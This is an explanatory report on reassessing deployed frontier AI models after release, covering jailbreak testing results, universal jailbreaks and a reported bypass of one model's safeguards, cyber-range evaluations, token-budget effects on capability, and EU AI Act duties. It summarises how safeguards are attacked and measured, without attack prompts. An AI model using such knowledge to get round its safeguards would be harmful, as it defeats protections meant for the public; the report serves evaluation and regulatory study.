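# Periodic reassessment of deployed general-purpose AI models: what the rules require and whether one approval before release is enough

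## Why an unchanged model may need testing again

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and companies can build it into many products. The large language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. A model's provider is the company that develops it and places it on the market. Providers of the most capable models usually test them for dangerous abilities before release, often with outside help, and then keep them in service for months or years. Reassessment means judging again, with new evidence, whether a model in service is still acceptably safe.

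A deployed model may need testing again even if its weights have not changed, because a safety test does not measure the weights alone. The weights are the numbers that training fixes and that determine how the model responds to an input. Once the provider stops training, they stay the same, so a copy on a server a year later is identical to the one the testers examined. If a safety test measured only the weights, and the testers did their work properly, a second round would give the same answer.

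### What the provider deploys and what the test covers

Users of a commercial chatbot never interact with the weights alone. The provider adds a system prompt, instructions and background information that the model receives before the user types anything. It may also connect the model to tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Filters check the model's inputs and outputs. "Affordances" are the means of acting that a model has because of how it is deployed, such as its tools, internet access and computing time.

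Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harm. Some are part of the model's weights, such as refusals learned in training. Others, such as filters and limits on who has access, are outside the weights. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5, with fewer, went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. The two products had the same weights but different risks, because a request that Fable 5's filters would stop might get through in Mythos 5.

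Before release, testers try to find out how much harm a model could do without safeguards and how well its safeguards withstand attack. They assess the potential harm through elicitation, which means bringing out the most the model can do, for example with better prompts, better tools or more computing time. They test the safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, which are inputs or series of inputs that get the model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent.

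Both results depend on who did the testing and with what resources. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, through simulated computer networks with a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The model's performance was still improving when it reached the limit, and AISI expected a bigger budget to bring further gains. The score therefore depended on the budget as well as the model. Safeguard test results also depend on the tester, and some testers now report how much it cost to break the safeguards. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI attacked four models under identical conditions. According to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), breaking the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6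 Sol held. These results reflect the attacks that FAR.AI knew how to make in July.

A test before release establishes how the model and its safeguards behaved against the attacks and elicitation methods that the testers knew at the time. Fable 5 shows how soon someone outside the test can find something new. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private firms and the company's own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch on 9 June. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities at once. On 12 June the government imposed export controls after learning that researchers at Amazon had a way round the safeguards. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it suspended the model for everybody.

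People still disagree about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes it as minor, because several weaker models could find the same software flaws and every model the company tried could reproduce the single demonstration of how to exploit one. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Axios that the government's reaction seemed far out of proportion to the research. Her view is not quite independent confirmation, since Anthropic had shared the Amazon report with her and has an obvious interest in the answer. But even if the bypass was serious, the pre-release finding still held, because it concerned universal jailbreaks and Amazon had found a narrower kind of attack. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak before 9 June, and Anthropic knew of none when it brought the model back on 1 July.

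### Four things that can change

Four things can change after a model is tested and released: its weights, the system around them, the way people use the model, and the skill of those who attack and test it.

The need for retesting is easiest to understand when the weights change, because the model is no longer the same one. For example, a provider may keep training a model after release to make it better at programming, and then deploy the result.

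The system around a model can change while the weights stay the same, and changing it takes less effort than changing the weights. A provider can rewrite the system prompt, connect the model to a new tool, let it compute for longer before it answers, or loosen a filter that has been annoying customers. Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 block some requests that are probably harmless, as a precaution, and the company can widen or narrow that margin. After the Amazon finding, it trained a new filter that, by its own figures, stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* noted that the new filter also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding work. Anthropic intends to keep refining the filter to reduce these mistakes, and each refinement makes the product slightly different from the one that testers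 last examined.

Changes in how a model is used are harder to track. A model that testers expected to be a writing assistant may a year later be answering a bank's customers or running unattended in a chain of other programs. Other companies set up many of these uses, and the provider may learn of them late or not at all. The number of users also matters, because a fault that occurs once in a million conversations is unlikely to appear in a small trial but will occur daily in a service with enough users.

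Attackers and testers also become more skilled as they invent techniques, publish them and copy one another. With better elicitation, testers bring out abilities that the model already had at release but that nobody had yet managed to show. This is the most direct answer to the objection about identical copies, because the correct judgement of a model may change even when the model, its prompt and its filters stay the same.

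The risk from an unchanged model can fall as well as rise. Anthropic, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, has proposed grading jailbreaks on four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily someone can get hold of it. A technique that needs a specialist in June may be on a public forum by December, which would raise its grade on the last criterion. But as other companies release stronger models, some of them free to download, the jailbreak adds less to the tools already available, and a reassessment could reasonably find that the model poses less risk than it did.

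Of the four, the provider controls only the weights and the surrounding system. It can influence use through its terms of service and its choice of customers, but it does not control what millions of people will try or what attackers learn. A provider that publishes its weights for download has even less control, since anyone who has them can train them further or run the model without the filters.

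The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI *Code of Practice* (2025) has much the same list. Companies that sign it must revisit their judgement of a model when, among other things, there is further training, new tools, more computing time, a material change in use, or developments that undermine the earlier tests or improve testing methods. They must also leave a safety margin at the outset for abilities that testers may have missed and for attackers who may get round safeguards, so their judgement before release already includes a guess about what will happen afterwards.

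### Four duties that are easy to confuse

Rules on AI models impose several duties related to safety over time, and people often confuse them. An imaginary model, Heron, can help show how they differ.

In February, Heron's provider and two outside teams spend three weeks trying to get the model to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. They record what it can do and how often the safeguards stop them. The provider judges the risk acceptable and releases Heron in March.

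*Post-market monitoring* is the continuous collection of information about a model after release, which may not involve testing the model again. From March the provider reads complaints, analyses usage patterns, pays outsiders who report weaknesses and watches public forums for mentions of Heron. In May it notices that a growing number of accounts are using the model to look for flaws in other people's websites.

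In August criminals use Heron to break into a software company. The provider reports the incident to the authorities, giving the dates, the damage, the chain of events and its response. A signatory of the Code has five days to report a serious breach like this after learning that its model was involved.

In September the provider brings testers back to reassess Heron. They use the techniques available by then and test Heron with the tools customers have connected to it since the spring. The provider must then decide again whether the risk is acceptable. It may leave Heron as it is, strengthen a filter, restrict access or withdraw the model.

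In practice, these activities overlap. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code's light evaluations, monitoring, and incident tracking and reporting as parts of one continuous process. The light evaluations may be just an automated set of questions that the provider runs from time to time. Signatories also support monitoring by giving outside evaluators free access to a model, so much testing can count as monitoring. Reassessment differs because it ends with a decision about whether the model should stay on sale. A provider can monitor a model diligently for two years and report every incident on time without making that decision again.

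Monitoring, incident reporting and reassessment also draw on different evidence. Monitoring shows what users have tried, which testers often fail to imagine, but it cannot reveal an ability that nobody has used yet. An incident report describes one event, usually after the harm has occurred. A new test can find an ability before anyone misuses it, provided that the testers think to look for it. Monitoring results and incident reports therefore commonly feed into reassessment, and may trigger it.

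### What sets off a reassessment

A rule that requires reassessment must specify when it is due. A calendar trigger requires it after a set time. For example, Heron's provider must repeat its judgement every September, whatever has happened in between. An event trigger requires it when something specified happens, such as a serious breach or the provider's decision to give Heron access to a new tool. Many sets of rules use both. The Code combines a list of events with a six-monthly report for the most capable models, subject to exceptions.

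The two kinds of trigger do not suit all four sources of change equally well. The provider decides when to add new training or a new tool, so a rule can require a new test before the change reaches customers. Shifts in use and in attackers' skill mostly build up without a clear date, so an event trigger works on them only if somebody notices and agrees that the threshold has been passed. For Fable 5, the event came from outside Anthropic, first through researchers at Amazon, one of its partners, and then through a government order, and it led to new tests. Anthropic says the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. A calendar trigger works even if nobody notices a change, but the test may fall due in a quiet month and miss changes in the busy one that follows.

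### Why the question is sharpest for the most capable models

If a model can do little harm even with its safeguards off, a new jailbreak changes little. As models become more capable, the judgement that they are safe to sell depends more on their safeguards, which attackers are trying to bypass. EU law reserves its strictest duties for models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm in the Union that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

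Recent tests give an idea of the cyber capabilities that safeguards now have to hold back. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results from a much harder simulation, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run without human help, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. OpenAI had been offering GPT-6 Astra to customers since September. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results don't show what a customer could get the models to do.

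That hidden ability may be larger or smaller than the test results suggest. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that there were no human defenders, that the network was small and unlike those of most organisations, and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI expected that better tools, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes its advice to read them as "a floor, not a ceiling". The simulation had taken five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security firm Irregular on its own set of challenges, found that the same model solved 39% of those in the "hard" class, compared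 with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none in the class above. The two sets of figures do not conflict, but comparing them cannot show whether the model changed between the tests, because the tests were different.

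## How quickly a pre-release safety result goes out of date

To measure how fast a safety result ages, a researcher could keep one model's weights, filters and settings unchanged and attack it at release, then again three, six and twelve months later with whatever methods had appeared since the previous round. If breaking the safeguards took less effort each time, the size of the drop would show how fast the result was going out of date. Nobody appears to have published such a study. The most capable commercial models are hard to study this way because only the provider can keep them unchanged, and providers keep adjusting their filters. Anyone can download an open-weight model and keep it unchanged, but according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), basic techniques cheaply remove the refusals that developers train into such models. Later tests would therefore have little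 further decline to measure.

The available evidence comes from experiments done for other purposes. Some compare the safeguards of different models, some run old attacks against new models, and some give a single model more computing time or better tools. Safeguard and capability results need separate treatment because a safeguard result goes out of date when somebody finds a new attack, while a capability result goes out of date when somebody gets better performance from the same weights than the testers did.

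### Expert hours needed to break safeguards

AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its trends report compares two unnamed leading models released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the areas that companies defend most heavily. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first model, because a publicly known weakness was enough. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The two attacks worked about equally well.

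That is a roughly fortyfold improvement between two products, but it does not show what happened to either model's safeguards after its test. The first result does suggest how safeguards might decay. It took ten minutes because the attack had already been worked out by somebody else, whereas the seven hours included working one out. If someone published the seven-hour attack and the provider did nothing, the next attacker would presumably need only minutes too. On this reading, safeguards hold until an attack becomes known and may then lose most of their value within a day, rather than weakening steadily over time.

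A figure in hours also means little without the subject of the requests and the name of the provider. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his AISI team's work, Davies (2025) reported that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. That thirtyfold gap within one model is nearly as large as the gap between the two releases. Recent models from different providers took from about 30 minutes to about five hours to break. Davies called time-to-break a "pretty rough" metric and warned against thinking that defenders had nearly won, because his team had come up with more sophisticated attacks every time defenders made progress.

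By the end of 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. In February 2026 it announced a technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. AISI plans regular editions of its trends report, which could provide a series of results over time if they retested the same models, but its list of posts up to late October 2026 includes no second edition.

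### Newer models against older attacks

Judged only by published attacks, safeguards are getting stronger. *JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 models, four from Meta's Llama series and eight from OpenAI's GPT series, and found that the methods succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within one family. It counted an attack as successful only if the answer supplied the harmful content in full, since a model may agree to a request and then produce nothing useful. An older study that counted agreement as success would have overstated how well the attacks worked, so some of the apparent progress between an old study and a new one may come from the scoring.

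The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in a November update led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also found that methods of training models to resist attack had continued to improve. It found that prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page, was succeeding less often. Together with AISI's fortyfold figure, these findings show that safeguards have improved across releases, at least where companies have invested in them, which is evidence against any general claim that safeguards get worse with time.

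The investment seems to matter more than the models' growing ability. AISI compared models' scores on a standard science benchmark with their resistance to attack in a public competition, and the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. *JailMeter* adds that larger models can be more vulnerable once an attack gets past their training, because they are better at carrying out complicated instructions.

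Part of the improvement also comes from developers' familiarity with the attacks. The AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons says in its *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) that developers may increasingly set up their systems to refuse prompts that look like known jailbreaks. A provider that trains its filters on last year's attacks and then reruns those attacks will get a reassuring score even if newer attacks would succeed.

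A new release can also be more vulnerable to attack than the one before. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used an attacking model that worked without a human expert for a matter of days, and counted an answer as harmful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. Claude Opus 4.8 gave 1,315 harmful answers and Claude Fable 5 gave 620. Fable 5.1, a later update, gave 1,282, although the researchers used only half as many families of attack on it. On matched attacks, the update lost most of Fable 5's improvement over Opus 4.8. The kind of request that worked best also changed, from technical requests in Opus 4.8 to requests for information in Fable 5. The study recommends testing every version separately, even after a minor upgrade. But because it compares three different models, it doesn't show whether any of them became easier to break without being changed.

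### Repairs that leave the weights alone

A provider can also strengthen a deployed model's safeguards without retraining it. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July with its new filter, the underlying model had not fundamentally changed, according to Lacsina's *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban. Here's what changed*. The filter sends attempts to find or exploit software flaws to the older Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5.

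The FAR.AI tests came four weeks later. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes how FAR.AI collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques and ran 1,500 attacks based on them against each of four models. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area of risk. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at about $58 for a working one, and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278. It found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost of breaking them this way above $14,200. This result is compatible with the 620 harmful answers in the other study, which counted single harmful answers even if the attack did not work across a whole area.

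Fable 5 has the closest thing to a public history of repeated attacks on one set of weights, made up of the tests before its launch, Amazon's bypass and the FAR.AI attacks. Nobody can fit a rate of decay to this history, because both the filter and the attackers changed. According to Anthropic's figures, though, a safeguard result can improve within weeks on the same weights. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that it is setting up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock.

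AISI points out that developers of open-weight models cannot patch a weakness once other people are running the model on their own machines, so an attack that works on a given copy keeps working.

### The same weights with a larger budget

Evidence on capability comes closer to the ideal experiment because testers can run the same weights twice and change only the resources the model has. The simplest change is to the number of tokens it may use. Evaluators usually cap this number to keep tests affordable. Until late 2025 the cap made little difference, since most models got stuck early and extra tokens didn't help.

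In March 2026 AISI and Irregular published results from their private sets of cyber tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and about 8% of its tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that solves 5% of tasks at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each would add a little over 5 points. AISI warns that a jump of that size could carry a model past a threshold that matters for its risk assessment.

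Runs at the 50-million limit cost AISI about $10 each on average, and none cost more than $60. Testing is expensive because testers must repeat many tasks many times to get a reliable success rate, whereas a criminal who needs only one success can stop after the first.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) looked beyond cyber security. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general academic knowledge. Each model had five attempts at each task, with 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, which is 10 to 1,000 times the usual allowance. It could summarise its earlier work when its memory filled up and submit up to 999 answers. The researchers told it whether each answer was right in only one of the two versions of the experiment. They deliberately kept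 these methods simple, so the results are a lower bound on what the models could do.

The gains depended on the task. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a mid-2026 summary of this work, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on software engineering and about 22% on mathematics and academic questions. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations scored using doctors' criteria, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Extra computing seems to help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program. This is especially concerning for cyber risk, because a model can try an exploit and see whether it works.

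AISI also expresses the gain as a time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. For models at the current frontier, the same increase in tokens raised the estimate from roughly two hours to 14. Two release reports on the same model could therefore give horizons of two hours and 14 hours because the tests used different numbers of tokens.

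Longer tasks need more tokens, so a token cap hides the hardest abilities first. AISI recorded the fewest tokens with which any model had solved each of 289 software and cyber tasks. This number grew roughly as a power of the time a person would need, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. If tokens were the only limit, a budget 20 times larger should therefore lengthen the horizon at least twentyfold. The horizon grew six- or sevenfold, which suggests that models also fail at long tasks for other reasons. AISI cautions that the relationship varies a good deal from task to task and that it has tested only these two fields.

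These experiments measure how much a test with a small budget underestimates a model's abilities, not how quickly its result goes out of date. The result goes out of date when customers later spend more on the model than the testers did. AISI expects this to become easier as the price per token falls, so abilities that cost too much to use at release may become affordable without any change to the weights.

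Some apparent gains come from a newer version of the model. Developers often give evaluators checkpoints, which are versions saved during training, and AISI received two of Claude Mythos Preview. McFadyen and colleagues used the newer one, which was the first model to solve both of AISI's simulated networks from start to finish. AISI's first report on Mythos Preview covered the older one, so differences between the two sets of results may come partly from the change in checkpoint.

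### Better tools and newer tests

The software around a model, which testers call a scaffold, also affects its score. A scaffold gives the model tools, organises its work into steps and supplies standing instructions. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model, and the model's success rate on AISI's cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With the best scaffold, the model also reached a 25% success rate using only about 13% of the tokens it needed with an ordinary one. This is one of the cleaner measurements of how much later work can add to a model's performance, because the base model stayed the same, but it covers only one model and one kind of task.

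The same report gives a larger figure for SWE-bench, a public set of software problems, where the best scaffolds from outside developers raised the average success rate by almost 40% in late 2024. This figure is harder to interpret because it compares the strongest agent available at each date with the strongest plain model, and the two may be based on different models. The gap has since narrowed, and AISI cannot tell whether scaffolds have less left to add or the benchmark has become too easy.

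A test that has become too easy can make an old result seem valid for longer than it is. By May 2026, AISI was reporting success rates near 100% for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite, which take a human up to 12 hours. If someone repeated the suite a year later with much better tools, the scores could hardly rise, and the retest would wrongly suggest nothing had changed.

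Harder tests reveal more, but their results can't be compared with earlier ones. According to The Jakarta Post, AISI reported in December that the two Astra models had carried out original security research on their own in a new simulation. AISI had not seen any model do this before, and it believes the models' abilities exceed what it reported. Nobody knows whether a similar release test would have caught this behaviour when GPT-6 Astra went on sale.

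### How large a difference has to be

A different score on a retest does not necessarily mean that the model has changed. Many open models receive a hidden preamble that includes today's date, which the software usually fills in automatically. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) ran six fairly small open models on four benchmarks and changed only that date. Between two plausible dates in 2024–2026, a median of 6.6% of questions switched between right and wrong. The overall score moved by only about 2 points because most of the switches cancelled out. Moving the date by a single day switched 4.3% of the answers.

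The date also affected jailbreaks. On one small Llama model, switching to another plausible date made 15% to 32% of previously successful jailbreaks fail, though nobody had patched anything. Zahran and colleagues also checked 11 widely used evaluation programs and found that none fixes the date by default. When the team fixed the date and all other settings, the models gave the same output every time.

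By this standard, a 2-point change in the average on a retest is not evidence of a real change, and the failure of a single known jailbreak is weak evidence of a repair. AISI's 10-point gain from a better scaffold is large enough to take seriously, and the longer time horizons even more so. It is unclear whether the largest commercial models are affected as strongly by the date. Those models are also harder for outsiders to retest, because the provider may have changed the system without announcing it.

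### Attacks that stay secret

The published figures can't be combined into a single series because AISI counts hours of expert work, FAR.AI counts dollars, and the study of the Claude models counts harmful answers. Expert hours also depend on the experts' skill. AISI's team had been breaking safeguards for two years when Davies gave his talk, so repeating the seven-hour test would reflect a more practised team as well as an older model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has released the first version of a common method for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. The method may eventually make results from different testers comparable.

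Testers also withhold a lot of information, for understandable reasons. MLCommons treats every disclosure as irreversible and weighs it against the worst harm that could realistically follow. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tests and does not name the models in its trends report. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the seven-hour attack still takes seven hours on the same model today.

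The largest gap is unreported attacks. A criminal group or intelligence service that can get past a model's safeguards has good reason to keep its method secret, because the provider would block it. The public record therefore over-represents attacks that researchers found and wanted fixed, and probably misses many of those that stay useful longest. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses, reveal some of these attacks, but they give little incentive to a finder who can earn more by using the attack.

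FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in 1,000 randomly assembled attacks. When an event does not occur in n independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which here gives 0.3%. That limit applies only to attacks drawn at random from the same pool of public techniques, not to techniques from outside it. FAR.AI itself says that meeting its standard does not make a model secure.

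Secrecy also makes it hard to tell when safeguards failed. A published bypass shows that they had failed by the day it was disclosed, but they may have failed long before. It is not on record whether anyone else had found Amazon's way round Fable 5's safeguards, and kept it secret, before the US government acted on it.

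## What the EU AI Act requires after release

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. For certain high-risk AI systems, such as software that marks exams or sorts job applications, the Act specifies when an assessment expires and which changes require a new one. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have duties that continue after release, but no article sets an interval for retesting. Whether they must retest anyway depends on how one reads Article 55 and on what the European Commission, the EU's executive, is prepared to enforce.

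### Which models have systemic risk

Under the Act, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion arithmetic steps). A provider whose model reaches that figure must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission is reviewing the threshold. It can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts.

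Training compute is easy to count, but it reflects little of what happens to a model later. Further training by the provider adds to the total, so a model can cross the threshold after release. Extra computing time when the model is used does not count, although it sharply raised models' scores in AISI's cyber tests. The criteria for designation are broader and include a model's autonomy, its access to tools and its number of business users in the EU, so a model could come under the strictest duties because many companies adopted it.

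The Act also has a procedure called reassessment, which is narrower than the reassessment discussed so far. If the Commission designates a model as posing systemic risk, the provider can ask it to reconsider the designation after six months at the earliest. The Commission then decides which rules apply to the model, without deciding whether the model is still acceptably safe.

### Article 55 and its four duties

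Article 55 places four duties on the provider of a model with systemic risk:

- Under point (a), the provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, and the provider must document it.
- Under point (b), it must assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level that may stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use.
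- Under point (c), it must keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. It must do so without undue delay.
- Under point (d), it must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Points (c) and (d) apply after release, since serious incidents mostly happen then and thieves can steal the weights at any time. It is less clear whether providers must repeat their testing. Heron's provider evaluated its imaginary model in February and documented the evaluation, and point (a) sets no date on which that evaluation stops counting.

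The Code of Practice fills much of this gap with six-monthly reports and a list of events, but only for companies that sign it. Providers may use the Code to show compliance until a European standard replaces it. Those that do not must show the Commission by other adequate means that they comply with Article 55. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta has not signed, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have.

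### The argument for a continuing duty

Point (b) covers risks from "use", and most use comes after release. A risk assessment that stopped when Heron went on sale in March could hardly cover the suspicious accounts its provider noticed in May. A provider could reply that the article concerns risks that *may* stem from use, and that a careful company can foresee these before it sells anything. But these risks become harder to foresee as customers connect the model to tools that nobody had thought of at release.

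Point (a) refers to the state of the art, which changes over time. By the time AISI could give a model 50 million tokens per attempt, an evaluation capped at 2.5 million no longer reflected the best available method. The phrase "reflecting the state of the art" describes the protocols and tools but doesn't say when they must meet that standard. It could apply only on the day of the test, in which case the old evaluation would remain compliant, or for as long as the model is on the market, in which case the evaluation would stop complying even if the model had not changed.

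The recitals, the numbered paragraphs that open an EU law and explain its purpose, are more helpful. Courts use them to interpret the articles. Under recital 114, providers should "continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks", with post-market monitoring and appropriate measures along the model's entire life cycle. Recital 115 covers serious incidents caused by a model's development or use, and extends cybersecurity protection along the life cycle where appropriate.

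The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 define that life cycle. It begins with the large pre-training run, the first and most expensive stage of training, and everything the provider later does to develop the model belongs to the same model, even after release. The Commission's published questions and answers also state that different stages of a model's development "do not constitute different models". A provider must evaluate a new model before release, but an update that counts as the same model could reach customers without a fresh evaluation unless the duty to evaluate continues. Such an update might make a model more likely to give harmful answers. In one red-team study, Claude Fable 5.1 gave about twice as many harmful answers as Fable 5, although whether the two are the same model in the Commission's sense depends on how Anthropic trained Fable 5.1.

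Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, holds the same view. In October 2026 she said the Act can keep up with the technology because its rules cover the life cycle of models, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

### The argument against it

A provider's lawyer would start by comparing Article 55 with the rest of the Act. Article 9 requires risk management for high-risk systems to continue throughout the system's life, with regular review, and Article 44 limits how long certificates last. The legislators therefore knew how to write a continuing duty and an expiry date, but they put neither into Article 55. Recitals can clarify an article, but EU courts do not let them create an obligation that the article lacks.

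Recital 114 also helps the provider in one respect, because it calls for evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market" and uses "continuously" only for assessing and mitigating risk. A company could argue that it can test once and then keep its assessment up to date through monitoring alone, by reading complaints, tracking incidents and reviewing new research. The lawyer would add that a company should be able to foresee what will get it fined, which it can't do if the law doesn't contain the deadline.

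The text best supports a position between the two, in which Article 55 implicitly requires reassessment after certain events but no testing at fixed intervals. Point (b), read with recital 114, makes risk assessment a continuing duty, since the words "use" and "continuously" are hard to read any other way. An assessment has to rest on evidence, so when a new kind of jailbreak or a new tool undermines the evidence from February, a provider that still relies on it is no longer really assessing the risk. As far as the public record shows, no court has yet ruled on the point.

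EU law also limits how much testing the Commission can demand. Any measure must be proportionate, meaning suitable for its aim, no more burdensome than an equally effective alternative, and not excessive for what it achieves. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply this principle to model testing in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Several of them work at the AI Office but write in a personal capacity. They accept that estimates of a model's risk may change over its life cycle, and think an evaluation should reflect the latest estimate. They also want an evaluation to be sensitive enough to detect meaningful changes in performance. AISI's narrow cyber suite is no longer sensitive enough for the strongest models.

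One proposal is to begin with cheap tests and move to expensive ones only when the results call for it. It compares three ways to evaluate the risk that criminals use a model to find unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval points the model to the segments of code that contain a planted flaw, so a model that fails with this help is unlikely to succeed in real conditions. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work but takes more effort to set up, and CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to cost the most. A regulator might require only HonestCyberEval unless there were signs of higher risk. Under this approach, a regulator could easily justify a quick check of a deployed model at almost any time, but would find it harder to justify a full set of tests without a reason.

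### How the Act treats high-risk systems

The Act explicitly requires providers to reassess high-risk AI systems after certain changes. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, these systems include exam scoring, software that sorts CVs, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery. The provider must assess a high-risk system against the Act's requirements before putting it on the market and, under Article 43 of the Act as adopted in 2024, again after a substantial modification. A substantial modification is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in service, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

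When an independent inspection body, known as a notified body, does the assessment, it issues a certificate. Article 44 limits certificates to four years for the uses listed in the Act, such as biometric identification, and five years for AI covered by EU product-safety law, such as medical devices. The provider can have a certificate extended only after a reassessment.

This calendar trigger does not apply to most of the listed uses, including hiring, credit and education, because the provider carries out the assessment itself and no outside body issues a certificate that could expire. These systems need a new assessment only after a substantial modification. Article 72 also requires post-market monitoring of all high-risk systems, in which the provider collects and analyses performance data throughout the system's life to check that it still complies.

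These rules, which set clear triggers for reassessment, do not apply yet. The Act originally set them to apply from August 2026 and August 2027. The AI Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms. The Act's rules already in force for models have no explicit triggers for reassessment.

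When both parts apply, the company that changes a model could have a less explicit duty to reassess than a company that builds on it. If a software company builds a credit-scoring system on Heron and Heron's provider later retrains the model, the software company might have to assess its system again, because the change could be a substantial modification. Heron's provider, which made the change and knows most about it, would have no equally explicit duty to test Heron again.

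### Models from before August 2025

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Under Article 111, providers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The models in the news during 2026, such as Claude Fable 5, came out later and get no extra time.

If an update belongs to the same model, as the Commission's view of the life cycle suggests, a provider that released a model in 2024 and has retrained it since could argue that the updated version also has until 2027 to comply. The oldest models, which also have the oldest tests, would then stay outside the rules longest. The argument looks weakest when an update changes a model's abilities so much that customers would regard it as a new product.

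### How the Commission can enforce the duties

The European Commission's enforcement powers over these providers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office held informal technical talks with providers before that date and continues to do so, and the Commission describes these talks as the Office's "first tool of choice". The formal steps begin with a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can ask for the documents that Article 55 requires and anything else it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission could use such a request to find out whether Heron's provider has evaluated the model since release.

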